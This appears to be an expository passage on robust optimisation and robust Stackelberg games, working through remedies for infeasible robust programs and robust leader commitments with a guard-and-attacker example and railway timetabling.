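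Minimising a ratio, such as cost per unit of output, can cause a similar problem. A standard method is to rescale the variables so that the denominator equals 1, but this creates an uncertain equation if the output is uncertain. Gorissen and colleagues suggest instead choosing a target ratio, checking whether some plan achieves it for every parameter value, and repeating this to find the lowest achievable target.

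### Removing variables that only record a state

Models of stocks and flows usually contain equations that cannot be turned into inequalities. For example, the stock at the end of a day equals the stock at the start plus the order minus the demand. If the final stock is a variable with a fixed value, this equation has no robust solution. But the final stock is only a record of what has happened, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend replacing it with its formula wherever it appears.

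If the shopkeeper has room for 6 units instead of 3, her constraints after the substitution are 0 ≤ 5 + q − d ≤ 6 for every demand d between 4 and 8, and any order q from 3 to 5 satisfies them. With room for only 3, the constraints after the substitution require both q ≥ 3 and q ≤ 2, so no order works. The substitution removes infeasibility that the modeller introduced, but not infeasibility caused by a real conflict between demands.

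Eliminating a variable is harmless if nobody has to choose it, but eliminating an actual decision leaves the solution without a value for it. For example, substituting x = 1/ζ solves ζx = 1 only if someone can choose x after learning ζ.

The choice of which variable to eliminate also affects the computation. Gorissen and colleagues give the constraints ζ₁x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ + ζ₂x₃ ≤ 5, in which all three variables may depend on ζ₁. Eliminating x₂ gives (1 − ζ₁)x₁ + (ζ₂ − 1)x₃ ≤ 4, which is still linear in the uncertain parameters. Eliminating x₃ produces the product ζ₁ζ₂, and eliminating x₁ produces 1/ζ₁, both of which are much harder to handle.

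### Guarding against less

If the demands really conflict and no solution exists, the planner can shrink the uncertainty set until the problem has one. To deliver 5 units, the producer needs 5(2 + δ) ≤ 12, where δ is the largest error she allows in either coefficient, so she can guard against errors of up to 0.4 instead of 1. But she chose 0.4 to make the problem feasible, without learning anything new about the coefficients, and she has no guarantee if an error is larger.

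A budget on the deviations can make a problem feasible when the box does not. A contract for 4.5 units would be infeasible with the box but feasible with the budget of 1, which allows an output of 4.8. However, a budget has no effect when each constraint contains only one uncertain number, as with the two depots. Roos and den Hertog point out that this is usually the case when the uncertainty is in the right-hand sides.

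Train timetables have the same structure. In *The Concept of Recoverable Robustness, Linear Programming Recovery, and Railway Applications*, Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues require the scheduled time for each leg of a journey to be at least as long as the leg takes. Suppose a journey has ten legs of 20 minutes each, and any one of them, but only one, may take 3 minutes longer. Because any leg might be the slow one, a robust timetable has to allow 23 minutes for each. The scheduled journey then takes 230 minutes, although the train never needs more than 203. If the railway must also keep the scheduled journey below 220 minutes, the robust problem has no solution.

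### When a constraint should be hard

The remaining remedies allow some violations, which would be a mistake for some problems. Goerigk and Schöbel mention bridges, aircraft and nuclear power plants. A bridge, for example, has to stand whatever traffic crosses it. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that bridge engineers already make parts thicker than their calculations require, typically by 30 to 50 per cent, and that a larger uncertainty set provides the same kind of margin.

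They also doubt that a small probability of failure is always a meaningful guarantee. The odds of a lottery describe roughly what will happen to someone who plays every week, because they take part in hundreds of draws, but a saver has only one pension, so long-run odds are less useful to them. If a constraint is truly hard and the uncertainty set is realistic, an empty feasible set is also useful, because it shows that none of the designs in the model is safe and that the engineer has to change the budget or the range of designs.

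Critics reply that most constraints do not have to hold in every case. Roos and den Hertog blame the conservatism of robust solutions on hard constraints and on treating each constraint separately, and they warn that users may go back to the nominal solution as a result. In Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's NETLIB experiments, guarding against errors of 1 per cent worsened some objectives by up to 10 per cent. Liebchen and colleagues consider classic robust optimisation unusable for timetables, because it requires a timetable that trains can follow unchanged despite every disturbance. The disagreement is largely about applications, since a railway can run a train three minutes late but nobody can repair a bridge after it has collapsed.

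### Allowing violations at a price

Fischetti and Monaci (2009) introduced light robustness in *Light Robustness*. It starts from the nominal program, and the planner sets a limit on how much nominal performance to give up. Among the plans within that limit, the method finds the one with the smallest weighted sum of the constraints' individual worst-case violations. Schöbel later extended the method to more general problems in *Generalized light robustness and the trade-off between robustness and nominal quality*.

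Suppose the producer insists on an output of 5, one unit below the nominal best. With the budget of 1, making 5 units of a single good could leave her 3 units of the resource short, while an even split would leave her at most half a unit short. Light robustness therefore selects the even split. No plan with this output is robust feasible, so she gives up the guarantee that she will have enough of the resource. When there are several constraints, she also has to choose the weights, and the selected plan can depend heavily on them.

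Fischetti and Monaci describe their approach as heuristic. In their experiments it sometimes matched the quality of stochastic or robust models and took less effort to formulate and solve. Roos and den Hertog object that the approach still considers each constraint's worst case separately. The equation ζx = 1 shows the consequence if we treat the shortfall below 1 and the excess above 1 as two violations and ignore the objective. For x between 1/2 and 1, the largest shortfall is 1 − x and the largest excess is 2x − 1. Their sum is x, so light robustness with equal weights gives x = 1/2, where ζx can fall short by 1/2. But a shortfall and an excess never occur together, and at x = 2/3 the error is at most 1/3 in either direction.

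Roos and den Hertog therefore add up the violations that occur together before taking the worst case. This worst-case total is usually too hard to compute for realistic problems, so they instead limit the expected total violation under the worst probability distribution that fits some basic information about the parameters. With uncertain right-hand sides, accepting an objective 1 per cent worse than the nominal one removed over 90 per cent of this violation in 47 of the 61 problems. With uncertain coefficients, the fully robust solution of one problem, greenbea, was 5.1 per cent worse than the nominal one, but accepting an objective just 0.1 per cent worse removed over 80 per cent of the violation.

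These results are encouraging, but adding up violations makes sense only if the violations are comparable. Roos and den Hertog did not know which constraints mattered most, so for uncertain right-hand sides they rescaled the constraints to give every right-hand side an absolute value of 1. A user who cares much more about one constraint than another would need different weights, and might prefer full protection despite its drawbacks.

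The globalised robust counterpart, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski present in their book, requires the constraints to hold throughout a normal range of parameter values. Outside that range it allows violations up to a fixed multiple of the distance from the range. The producer could take 1.6 to 2.4 as her normal range, in which she can always deliver 5 units. If both coefficients rise above 2.4 by the same amount, she is short of the resource by five times that amount, which is 3 units when both coefficients are 3. Unlike shrinking the uncertainty set, this method limits violations outside the range, but she has to specify the normal range and how fast violations may grow beyond it. The equation ζx = 1 still has no robust solution unless the normal range is a single value.

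### Repairing the plan later

Liebchen and colleagues proposed recoverable robustness for plans that someone can adjust after a disturbance. The planner chooses a plan and a recovery algorithm from a permitted class. The pair is recovery robust if, in every scenario considered, the algorithm turns the plan into a feasible one. If the only permitted algorithm leaves the plan unchanged, the problem reduces to classic robust optimisation.

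On the ten-leg journey, the railway could schedule 20 minutes for each of the first nine legs and 23 for the last. If an early leg takes 3 minutes longer, the train runs late until the last leg but still reaches the terminus on time. The published journey takes 203 minutes instead of 230, if passengers at the other stations accept a 3-minute delay.

The best place for the spare time depends on which delays matter. If the 3 spare minutes are on the last leg, a disturbance on the first leg makes the train late at nine stations, for a total delay of 27 minutes. If they are on the sixth leg, the total delay is never more than 15 minutes, but the train may reach the terminus late.

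The permitted repairs have to be limited, since otherwise the planner could leave the whole problem until the parameters were known. The limit may be on the cost of repairs, on how far the new plan departs from the old one, or on the computing power available. Beck, Büsing and Ljubić (2026) study a version with a limited number of recovery actions and budgeted uncertainty. The producer's contract for 5 units becomes feasible even with the box if she can buy 3 more units of the resource once she knows the coefficients, but she has to be sure that those units will be for sale.

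Repairs can also be difficult to compute. A railway may have to decide whether one train should wait for passengers from another, and each decision affects later connections. Liebchen and colleagues report that even quite restricted versions of this problem are PSPACE-hard, which makes them at least as hard as NP-hard problems and probably harder. They also identify a fundamental weakness in their basic timetable model, which assumes that the dispatcher knows every disturbance before adjusting anything, whereas in practice disturbances occur one after another. They therefore suggest fixed waiting rules, under which, for example, a local train waits up to 10 minutes for a high-speed train but a high-speed train does not wait for a local one. Dispatchers can apply such rules immediately, without knowing about later delays, and the railway can choose the waiting times together with the timetable.

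## Requiring one follower response to be best for every payoff

In a Stackelberg game, the uncertain payoffs appear in the constraint that the follower's response must be a best response. Kroer and colleagues point out that their treatment of this constraint differs from the one in robust optimisation. In their model, the follower chooses after the parameters are revealed, so his response can depend on them. The robust counterpart of a nominal program would instead require one response that is best for every parameter value, which they note is often infeasible.

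They also write that in their setting "there is no nominal program", which is too strong. The guard game has one, with a = 4, and their own experiments put intervals around the definite payoffs of a search game. The real difference is that the follower chooses a strategy only after the parameters are known. A nominal program doesn't show this, because when each parameter has only one value, it doesn't matter whether the follower chooses before or after learning it.

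### Applying the standard recipe

Suppose that a modeller overlooks the difference and treats the follower's strategy f as one more decision to fix in advance, alongside the leader's commitment r. The robust counterpart is then:

maximise the leader's payoff over r and f, subject to f ∈ BR(r, u) for every u in U.

We call such an f a uniformly best response to r. It must lie in every set BR(r, u), just as a robust feasible decision must lie in the feasible set for every parameter value.

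Kroer and colleagues arrive at the same condition differently. In their model, the payoffs u take their worst value for the leader, and then the follower chooses from BR(r, u). They consider reversing the order. Taken literally, this makes no sense, because the follower has no set of best responses until u has a value. They suggest that arguably the most natural interpretation is to look for a strategy that is a best response for every possible u.

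For a finite game, we can write the condition as a set of inequalities. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, express the method of checking the follower's replies one at a time, which solved the nominal guard game, as one linear program for each follower action j. The variables are the leader's probabilities xᵢ, and for every alternative action k the program includes the constraint

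Σ xᵢu(i, j) ≥ Σ xᵢu(i, k),

where u(i, j) is the follower's payoff when the leader plays i and he plays j. The robust version requires this for every u in U. If each payoff can lie anywhere between a lower limit L and an upper limit H, independently of the others, the hardest case has action j at its lower limits and action k at its upper limits. The constraint becomes

Σ xᵢ[L(i, j) − H(i, k)] ≥ 0.

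This is still linear, so the leader can solve one program per action and keep the best result, as before. She doesn't need to consider mixed responses, because a mixed response is uniformly best only if every action in it is, and one of those actions is at least as good for her as the mixture.

In the guard game, site 2 is uniformly best if 4p ≥ a(1 − p) for every a between 2 and 6. The hardest case is a = 6, which requires p ≥ 0.6. The leader's loss is 2p, so she chooses p = 0.6 and loses 1.2. Site 1 is uniformly best if a(1 − p) ≥ 4p even when a = 2, which requires p ≤ 1/3 and gives a loss of at least 4. With p free, the recipe recommends p = 0.6. This is sensible because, although the leader plans for a loss of 1.2 instead of the nominal 1, an error in a can no longer triple her loss.

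### When the possible payoffs overlap

Between p = 1/3 and p = 0.6, neither site is uniformly best.

| p | Attacker's expected gain at site 1 | Attacker's expected gain at site 2 | Uniformly best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 to 4.2 | 1.2 | Site 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 to 3.6 | 1.6 | None |
| 0.5 | 1 to 3 | 2 | None |
| 0.55 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 2.2 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 2.4 | Site 2 |

Suppose the guard has other duties that keep him at site 2 at least 45 per cent of the time, so that p can be at most 0.55. The leader can no longer make site 2 uniformly best. Only values of p up to 1/3 have a uniformly best response, which is site 1, and among these the leader does best at p = 1/3, with a loss of 4. If the guard must also spend at least 40 per cent of his time at site 1, p has to lie between 0.4 and 0.55 and the problem has no solution.

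The producer's problem had no solution because the resource might not be sufficient for the promised 5 units. Here, the attacker has a best response and the leader has a definite expected loss for every p between 0.4 and 0.55 and every a between 2 and 6. This problem has no solution only because we required the same response for every a.

Kroer and colleagues make the general argument that if the ranges of the follower's possible payoffs from two actions overlap, no single action can be guaranteed to always be a best response. This conclusion needs further premises, which their model with independent intervals partly supplies.

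First, the two payoffs must be able to vary separately, so that either can be high while the other is low. Suppose instead that both sites store the same metal, and each is worth its unknown price, a, to the attacker. At p = 0.55 he expects between 0.9 and 2.7 at site 1 and between 1.1 and 3.3 at site 2. These ranges mostly overlap, but site 2 is better for him at every price. Second, both actions must be ones the attacker might choose. If a third action always gives him a higher payoff than either, it doesn't matter how the two compare.

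The overlap must also persist for every commitment the leader can make. Each range depends on her commitment, and if p is unrestricted, she can separate the ranges by setting it to 0.6. In other cases no value of p separates them. Suppose the guard stops only a quarter of the attacks on the site where he is posted. The attacker then expects a(1 − p/4) from site 1 and 3 + p from site 2. An attacker with a = 6 prefers site 1 even if the guard is always there, because he expects 4.5 there and 4 at site 2. An attacker with a = 2 prefers site 2 even if the guard is always there, because he expects 3 there and 2 at site 1. Both preferences hold for every p, so no commitment has a uniformly best response, because the guard affects the attacker's payoffs too little to outweigh the leader's uncertainty about them.

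### Certainty about the response is a different aim

Kroer and colleagues also object to the requirement even when a solution exists. Users of robust models usually want the best possible worst-case payoff. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023), which deals with followers who respond suboptimally, likewise describes earlier robust work as optimising against the worst-case follower utilities. A leader who requires a uniformly best response instead maximises her payoff among the commitments for which she can be sure what the follower will do.

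These aims sometimes lead to the same commitment, as in the guard game with p free. A uniformly best response does limit the leader's worst-case loss, at least under the optimistic rule. Whatever the payoffs are, that response is among the follower's best, so he will choose a different one only if it is at least as good for her. But requiring such a response may exclude commitments with a lower worst-case loss.

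With p capped at 0.55, the requirement makes the leader worse off. The recipe recommends p = 1/3, where the attacker goes to site 1 and she loses 4. At p = 0.55 she can't tell which site he will attack, but she loses 2.7 if he attacks site 1 and 1.1 if he attacks site 2. Choosing p = 1/3 so that she knows the site in advance therefore makes her lose at least 1.3 more, whatever the value of a. The constraints that the requirement adds to the problem give her no extra protection here and only rule out her better options.

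An example in *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization* (Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt, 2022) shows how severe the requirement can be when the follower has a continuous choice. The leader chooses x and wants x + y to be small. The follower chooses y to minimise (u − 0.1)y, where u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. He takes the largest y his constraints allow if u is below 0.1, and the smallest if u is above 0.1. The same y can be best in both cases only if his constraints allow a single value, which happens only at x = 4, where y has to be 1. Requiring a uniformly best response would therefore leave the leader with x + y = 5. Beck and colleagues let the response vary with u and find that x = 1.5 guarantees her an x + y of at most 4.

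The requirement is more attractive for a single decision-maker. In linear programming, a solution is necessarily optimal if it is optimal for every possible value of the objective's coefficients, and possibly optimal if it is optimal for at least one. Gao and Inuiguchi, in *Robust Optimality Analysis for Linear Programming Problems with Uncertain Objective Function Coefficients*, suggest treating a necessarily optimal solution as a robust optimal one and develop a method for checking whether a given solution is necessarily optimal. Someone who finds such a solution would gain nothing from learning the coefficients. Many problems have no necessarily optimal solution, and one alternative is to look for a solution with the best worst-case achievement rate, which compares the value attained with the best attainable. Inuiguchi and Sakawa study this approach in *An Achievement Rate Approach to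 Linear Programming Problems*.

For a fixed p, the attacker's problem is a linear program of this kind, and a uniformly best response is a necessarily optimal solution to it. That solution is optimal for the attacker but may be very bad for the leader, who uses the robust model.

### How the best-response condition is written

According to Kroer and colleagues, the requirement would let us apply standard robust optimisation to any mixed-integer program (one in which some variables must be whole numbers) for a Stackelberg game. That is true, but the result depends on how the program expresses the best-response condition. The inequalities of Conitzer and Korzhyk compare the follower's actions directly, so their robust version requires only a uniformly best response. Other programs introduce a variable v for the highest payoff the follower can obtain, and their robust versions may require much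 more.

Bošanský and Čermák (2015), in *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, use such a variable in their program for games in which the players may move several times. They write each best-response inequality as an equation with a slack variable, because their algorithm works by setting some of the slacks to zero. In the guard game, the equations are

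v = a(1 − p) + s₁ and v = 4p + s₂.

Each slack is at least 0 and measures how much the attacker would lose by choosing that site instead of the better one. The slack of the site he chooses must be 0. Since v can't be lower than either payoff and must equal the payoff of the site he chooses, he must be choosing a best response.

This works when a is known. At p = 0.6 with an attack on site 2, v is 2.4, s₂ is 0 and s₁ is 2.4 − 0.4a, which falls from 1.6 at a = 2 to 0 at a = 6. Static robust optimisation, however, fixes every variable, including v and s₁, before a is revealed. The equation v = a(1 − p) + s₁ can then hold for every a only if p = 1, which means the guard always stands at site 1. Then v and s₁ are both 4, the attacker goes to site 2 and the leader loses 2. She could have lost only 1.2 at p = 0.6, where site 2 is also a best response for every a.

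This is the same problem that slack variables have under uncertainty, but it is easier to miss here because the program still has a solution. A solver would return p = 1 without warning. If p cannot exceed 0.55, the program has no solution, even though one follower response is best for every payoff at p = 1/3.

Leaving out the slack variables doesn't fully solve the problem. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, present DOBSS, the algorithm behind the patrol-scheduling system at Los Angeles airport. For a single type of follower, they write the condition for each action j as

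0 ≤ v − (payoff of j) ≤ (1 − qⱼ)M,

where qⱼ is 1 for the action the follower chooses and 0 for the others, and M is a large constant. For an action he doesn't choose, the condition only says that v is at least as large as its payoff. For the chosen action both sides are 0, so v has to equal its payoff. With v fixed, that is an uncertain equation whenever the payoff of the chosen action is uncertain.

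In the guard game with p free, this version gives the right answer, p = 0.6, but only because the leader knows exactly what site 2 is worth to the attacker. Suppose she knows only that its value is between 3.9 and 4.1. If the attacker chooses site 2, v can equal his payoff for all these values only if p = 0, but then the unguarded site 1 is better for him. If he chooses site 1, the corresponding equation requires p = 1, but then site 2 is better. The program therefore has no solution, even though site 2 is uniformly best when p is at least about 0.606.

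| Form of the condition | p free | p at most 0.55 | p free, site 2 worth 3.9 to 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of actions | p = 0.6, loss 1.2 | p = 1/3, loss 4 | p ≈ 0.606, loss 1.21 |
| Fixed value v, no slack variables | p = 0.6, loss 1.2 | No solution | No solution |
| Fixed value v and fixed slacks | p = 1, loss 2 | No solution | No solution |

With known payoffs, the three forms are equivalent. To keep them equivalent under uncertainty, we have to let v and the slacks depend on the payoffs, which gives neither player extra freedom. But the variables qⱼ represent the follower's choice. If we keep them fixed, he must have one response that is best for every possible payoff. If we let them vary too, he knows the payoffs when he chooses, as in the model of Kroer and colleagues.

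Other models of games with several possible payoff functions also let the follower's choice vary with the payoffs. In the Bayesian version of DOBSS, Paruchuri and colleagues give each type of follower his own v and qⱼ. In *Robust Bilevel Optimization with a Wait-and-See Follower* (Lefebvre and Thürauf, 2026), the follower learns the parameters before choosing, and the program includes a separate optimal response for each parameter value.

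### When the leader has to know the response

A here-and-now follower chooses before the parameters are known, so he gives a single response, but that response need not be uniformly best. Beck and colleagues describe a follower of this type who protects himself against the uncertainty by choosing the option with the best worst-case payoff. In the guard game, such an attacker would compare 2(1 − p), his worst-case payoff from site 1, with 4p from site 2. At p = 0.4 these are 1.2 and 1.6, so he would attack site 2 and the leader would lose only 0.8. Yet no response is uniformly best at p = 0.4, because site 1 would be better for him if a turned out to be 6.

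The requirement makes more sense if the leader has to prepare for the response. Suppose she must station a repair crew at one of the sites before the attack, the crew can't move in time, and having it at the wrong site adds c to her loss. Let p again be at most 0.55. If c is large enough, she should make sure she knows which site the attacker will choose.

But making an attack on site 1 certain is worthwhile only when c exceeds 10/3. If she leaves the target uncertain, she does best to station the crew at site 1, where she loses more from an attack. For p between 1/3 and 0.55, her worst-case loss is then the larger of 6(1 − p), if he attacks site 1, and 2p + c, if he attacks site 2. With c = 3, she can choose p = 0.375 and lose at most 3.75, compared with 4 if she makes an attack on site 1 certain. If she can estimate c, it is better to include the crew in the model than to require a uniformly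 best response. The requirement is appropriate if a crew at the wrong site would be unacceptable whatever the benefit, which makes it a hard constraint in the usual sense of robust optimisation.

A leader who needs this certainty should also leave a margin. At p = 0.6 and a = 6 the attacker is indifferent, and if he attacks site 1, the leader loses 2.4 instead of 1.2. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* warns that a leader's optimal strategy may perform much worse if the follower's response is even slightly suboptimal. She can guard against this by requiring site 2 to be better for the attacker by at least 0.5 for every a. The condition becomes 4p ≥ 6(1 − p) + 0.5, so she raises p to 0.65 and her loss rises from 1.2 to 1.3.

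## Committing against a follower who knows the payoffs

A leader who does not need to know the follower's response in advance can judge each commitment by the worst result it could bring her. Kroer and colleagues define her problem in this way. Let π(r, f) be the leader's payoff when she commits to r and the follower plays f. A robust commitment is a strategy r that solves

max over r of inf over u in U of max over f in BR(r, u) of π(r, f).

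The three operations follow the order of play. The leader commits to r, knowing only that the follower's payoff function u lies in U. Then u takes the value in U that is worst for her, given r. The follower, who knows u, moves last and plays a best response. The second "max" is the optimistic tie-breaking rule. The infimum may be reached only as a limit, but in a finite game it is an ordinary minimum, because for a given r the leader's payoff can take no more values than the follower has pure strategies.

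The solution guarantees the leader at least her worst-case payoff, whichever u in U occurs. Lefebvre and Thürauf point out that under the optimistic rule the follower and the uncertainty affect the leader in opposite ways, since he breaks ties in her favour while u takes its worst value for her. But he helps her only with ties, and otherwise pursues his own payoff.

Buchheim and Henke (2019), in *The bilevel continuous knapsack problem with uncertain follower's objective*, describe the same order of play with three actors: a leader, an imaginary adversary who picks the follower's objective, and the follower. The leader provides some capacity, and the follower fills it with the items most profitable to him for their size. Suppose she can provide up to 1.5 units of lorry space and he has one unit of each of two goods. She earns 3 for each unit of good 1 that he loads and loses 1 for each unit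 of good 2. If the ranges of his possible profits on the two goods overlap, she cannot tell which he will load first. With 1.5 units of space she gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 if he starts with good 1, and −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 if he starts with good 2, so she can guarantee herself 0.5. If she insisted on a uniformly best response, she would have to provide no space and would get nothing.

### What the follower knows

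The leader faces the same problem whether the follower learns the payoffs after she commits or has known them all along, because in both cases she commits without knowing a and he knows a when he attacks. The definition seems to describe the first case, in which the leader commits, the payoffs take their values and the follower learns them. For example, a thief who steals metal can look up its price after the guards have published their schedule. But an attacker may have known for years what site 1 is worth to him, and Buchheim and Henke motivate their model by saying only that the leader often does not know the follower's objective precisely. Parameters that are "revealed" before the follower moves may therefore just be ones he knew all along.

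For Kroer and colleagues, an equilibrium consists of the leader's robust commitment and a best response by the follower for every payoff function in U. In the guard game with p = 0.55, for example, the attacker chooses site 1 if a is above about 4.89, and site 2 otherwise. In larger games there may be uncountably many responses and no such short rule. The leader does not need the full list, because once she has r, she can work out the response for any particular u. She first computes the highest payoff the follower can obtain, then finds the strategy that is best for her among those that give him this payoff.

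The second step matters because their definition of equilibrium, read literally, allows any best response for each u. At p = 0.6 and a = 6 the attacker is indifferent, so an equilibrium could include an attack on site 1, in which the leader loses 2.4. The robust commitment is calculated assuming he attacks site 2, in which case she loses 1.2. The two definitions agree only if the listed responses also follow the optimistic rule.

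Goerigk, Kurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Connections between Robust and Bilevel Optimization*, treat the leader's decision alone as the solution when the follower sees the parameters before choosing. If the follower has to choose before learning them, they include the follower's decision too, because there is then only one such decision rather than one for each possible set of parameter values.

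### The guard game solved

The attacker prefers site 1 when a(1 − p) > 4p, or equivalently when a > 4p/(1 − p). For each p, we can therefore work out which site the attacker chooses at each value of a, and take the larger of the losses that can occur.

| p | Attacker chooses site 1 if | Loss at site 1 | Loss at site 2 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | always | 4.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | a > 2.67 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
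| 0.5 | a > 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.55 | a > 4.89 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | never (a tie at a = 6) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.65 | never | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

For p below 0.6, an attacker with a = 6 chooses site 1, so the worst-case loss is 6(1 − p), which falls towards 2.4 as p rises. At p = 0.6 the worst-case loss drops to 1.2, because even an attacker with a = 6 no longer prefers site 1. Above 0.6 it is 2p, which increases with p. The robust commitment is therefore p = 0.6, with a loss of 1.2. Compared with the nominal commitment, p = 0.5, it increases the leader's loss by 0.2 if a is 4 and reduces it by 1.8 if a is 6.

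We found the same commitment by requiring a uniformly best response. The two approaches give different results when the guard's other duties keep p at or below 0.55. The worst-case loss is still falling as p reaches this limit, so the leader chooses p = 0.55. She loses 2.7 if a is above 4.89 and 1.1 otherwise. Her choice is the same if p must also be at least 0.4. Requiring a uniformly best response led to a loss of 4 with only the upper limit and to no solution with both limits.

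In the variant where the guard stops only a quarter of the attacks on his site, no commitment has a uniformly best response. An attacker with a = 6 always goes to site 1, where the leader loses 6(1 − p/4). She minimises this loss by setting p = 1, which keeps the guard at site 1 all the time and limits the loss to 4.5. An attacker with a = 2 would then go to site 2, where she would lose 2. The guarantee is poor because the guard is weak, but the problem still has a sensible solution.

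| Version of the game | Loss with a uniformly best response | Loss with the robust commitment | Planned loss if a is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p free | 1.2 | 1.2 (p = 0.6) | 1 |
| p at most 0.55 | 4 | 2.7 (p = 0.55) | 1 |
| p from 0.4 to 0.55 | No solution | 2.7 (p = 0.55) | 1 |
| Guard stops a quarter of attacks, p free | No solution | 4.5 (p = 1) | 1.75 |

### Why the values always come in this order

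In each row of the table the losses fall, or stay the same, from left to right. This holds in general under the optimistic rule. Let u₀ be the nominal payoff function and suppose that it lies in U. In terms of the leader's payoffs, define

- V(fixed) as the largest π(r, f) for which f is in BR(r, u) for every u in U,
- V(robust) as the value of the max–inf–max problem,
- V(nominal) as the largest π(r, f) for which f is in BR(r, u₀).

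If no commitment has a uniformly best response, we set V(fixed) to minus infinity. Then V(fixed) ≤ V(robust) ≤ V(nominal).

For the first inequality, let r be any commitment with a uniformly best response f. For every u, f is one of the follower's best responses to r, so the best response that the leader prefers gives her at least π(r, f). Her worst-case payoff from r is therefore at least π(r, f). A robust commitment maximises the leader's worst-case payoff, so it also guarantees her at least π(r, f).

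For the second, take any r. Its worst case over U cannot be better than its result at u₀, because u₀ is in U. This is true of every r, so it is true of the best one.

The nominal value has to lie in the set. If the leader of the guard game plans for a = 4 but later learns that a is between 2 and 3, her robust commitment is p = 3/7. It limits her loss to 6/7, less than the nominal loss of 1.

V(nominal) is also only what the leader expects to get if u₀ is correct, and not what the nominal commitment guarantees.

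The second half of the proof works for every u in U, not just u₀, so a robust commitment can never guarantee more than the leader could get if she knew u. In the guard game, if she knew that a was 6, she would choose p = 0.6 and lose 1.2, so no commitment can guarantee a smaller loss. With p capped at 0.55, she would lose 2.7 even if she knew that a was 6. In both cases, learning a before committing would not improve her guarantee, which is poor in the second case because a = 6 is a bad value for her.

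In other games, the leader does worse simply because she doesn't know which kind of follower she faces. Suppose that one kind does what she wants only if p is at least 0.7, and another only if p is at most 0.3. If she knew which kind she faced, she could choose a suitable p, but no single p works for both.

### Ties under uncertainty

With pessimistic ties, the inner "max" in the definition becomes a "min". If a is 6, the leader then loses 2.4 at p = 0.6, because the indifferent attacker chooses site 1. At p = 0.601 he strictly prefers site 2 and she loses 1.202. She can bring her loss as close to 1.2 as she likes but cannot reach it, so no commitment is optimal. In the restricted games the tie-breaking rule makes no difference, because the worst case at p = 0.55 is an attack on site 1 by an attacker who prefers it. The leader's best guarantee there is 2.7.

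The optimum is attained under one rule and not the other because new best responses can appear in the limit. Suppose that a sequence of commitments approaches r and that, for a given u, some response is best against all of them. That response is also best against r, because the follower's payoffs change continuously, but others may become best at r too, as site 1 does when p falls to 0.6. These extra best responses cannot hurt the leader if the follower breaks ties in her favour, but they can if he breaks them against her. For each u, then, her optimistic payoff cannot jump down at r, and neither can its worst case over u. Every finite game therefore has a robust commitment under the optimistic rule, whatever the uncertainty set.

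For a pessimistic optimum to exist, *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives a stronger sufficient condition, which requires the set of best responses to be lower semicontinuous in addition to the usual smoothness and compactness. This means that any best response to one commitment must be close to a best response to each nearby commitment. The guard game violates the condition at p = 0.6 and a = 6, because an attack on site 1 is no longer a best response once p is even slightly higher. Kovacs and Kis (2026) report a similar difficulty in setting road tolls when drivers' costs are uncertain, where there may be no tolls that attain the supremum of worst-case revenue.

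Outside finite games, an optimum may not exist even without ties. Suppose the leader chooses x between 0 and 1 to minimise x − y, and the follower must pick the smallest whole number y that is at least x. At x = 0 he picks 0 and her objective is 0, while at x = 0.01 he picks 1 and her objective is −0.99. Smaller positive values of x bring her objective closer to −1, but it never reaches −1. Lefebvre and Thürauf prove that this cannot happen in their class of linear problems if all the follower's variables are continuous, or if the leader's options and the uncertainty set are both discrete.

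The choice of rule depends partly on what the follower is like. Buchheim and Henke prefer the pessimistic rule because it fits with robustness, as both make the leader consider the worst case over some set of choices. In their three-actor description, the adversary can also choose among the follower's best responses. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, favour the optimistic rule for games with a single follower. They argue that it could be reasonable to assume that an indifferent follower picks the response the leader prefers. They are more cautious about several followers who play a game among themselves, because the equilibrium the leader prefers may be worse for the followers than another, which gives them a reason not to play it. Beck and colleagues suggest that the optimistic rule may suit energy markets in which regulation is strong enough to secure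 cooperation.

An indifferent attacker has no obvious reason to choose the option that is better for the guard. If the leader can vary p freely, this hardly matters, since moving from 0.6 to 0.601 breaks the tie in her favour and adds only 0.002 to her loss. It matters more when she has few options. If shifts allow only multiples of 0.2, p = 0.6 is still best under the optimistic rule, with a loss of 1.2. Under the pessimistic rule, p = 0.6 gives a loss of 2.4, so she does better with p = 0.8 and a loss of 1.6.

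A leader who stays very close to the tie is still exposed to slightly suboptimal responses, as Bulinski and colleagues also warn. At p = 0.61, an attacker with a = 6 who chooses site 1 lowers his expected gain by only 0.1 but raises the leader's loss from 1.22 to 2.34.

### A follower who must choose without knowing

The robust commitment assumes a wait-and-see follower, who knows the parameters when he chooses. A here-and-now follower chooses before they are revealed, an order that Beck and colleagues give as leader, follower, uncertainty. If he maximises his own worst-case payoff, he solves an ordinary static robust problem with the leader's commitment given. In *Exact and Heuristic Methods for Γ-Robust Min-Max Problems*, Beck (2026) studies such a follower choosing among items of uncertain value. The follower assumes that up to Γ of the values will fall short of their nominal level and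 picks the best selection under that assumption.

In the guard game, the cautious attacker from the last section acts like an informed attacker with a = 2, so he chooses site 2 whenever p is at least 1/3. The leader would choose p = 1/3 against him and expect to lose 2/3.

This plan fails badly if the attacker is informed. At p = 1/3 and a = 6, he expects 4 from site 1 and 4/3 from site 2, so he attacks site 1 and the leader loses 4, six times what she expected. The same happens for every a above 2. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If she chooses p = 0.6 to guard against an informed attacker and he turns out to be uninformed and cautious, he attacks site 2 and she loses 1.2 instead of 2/3.

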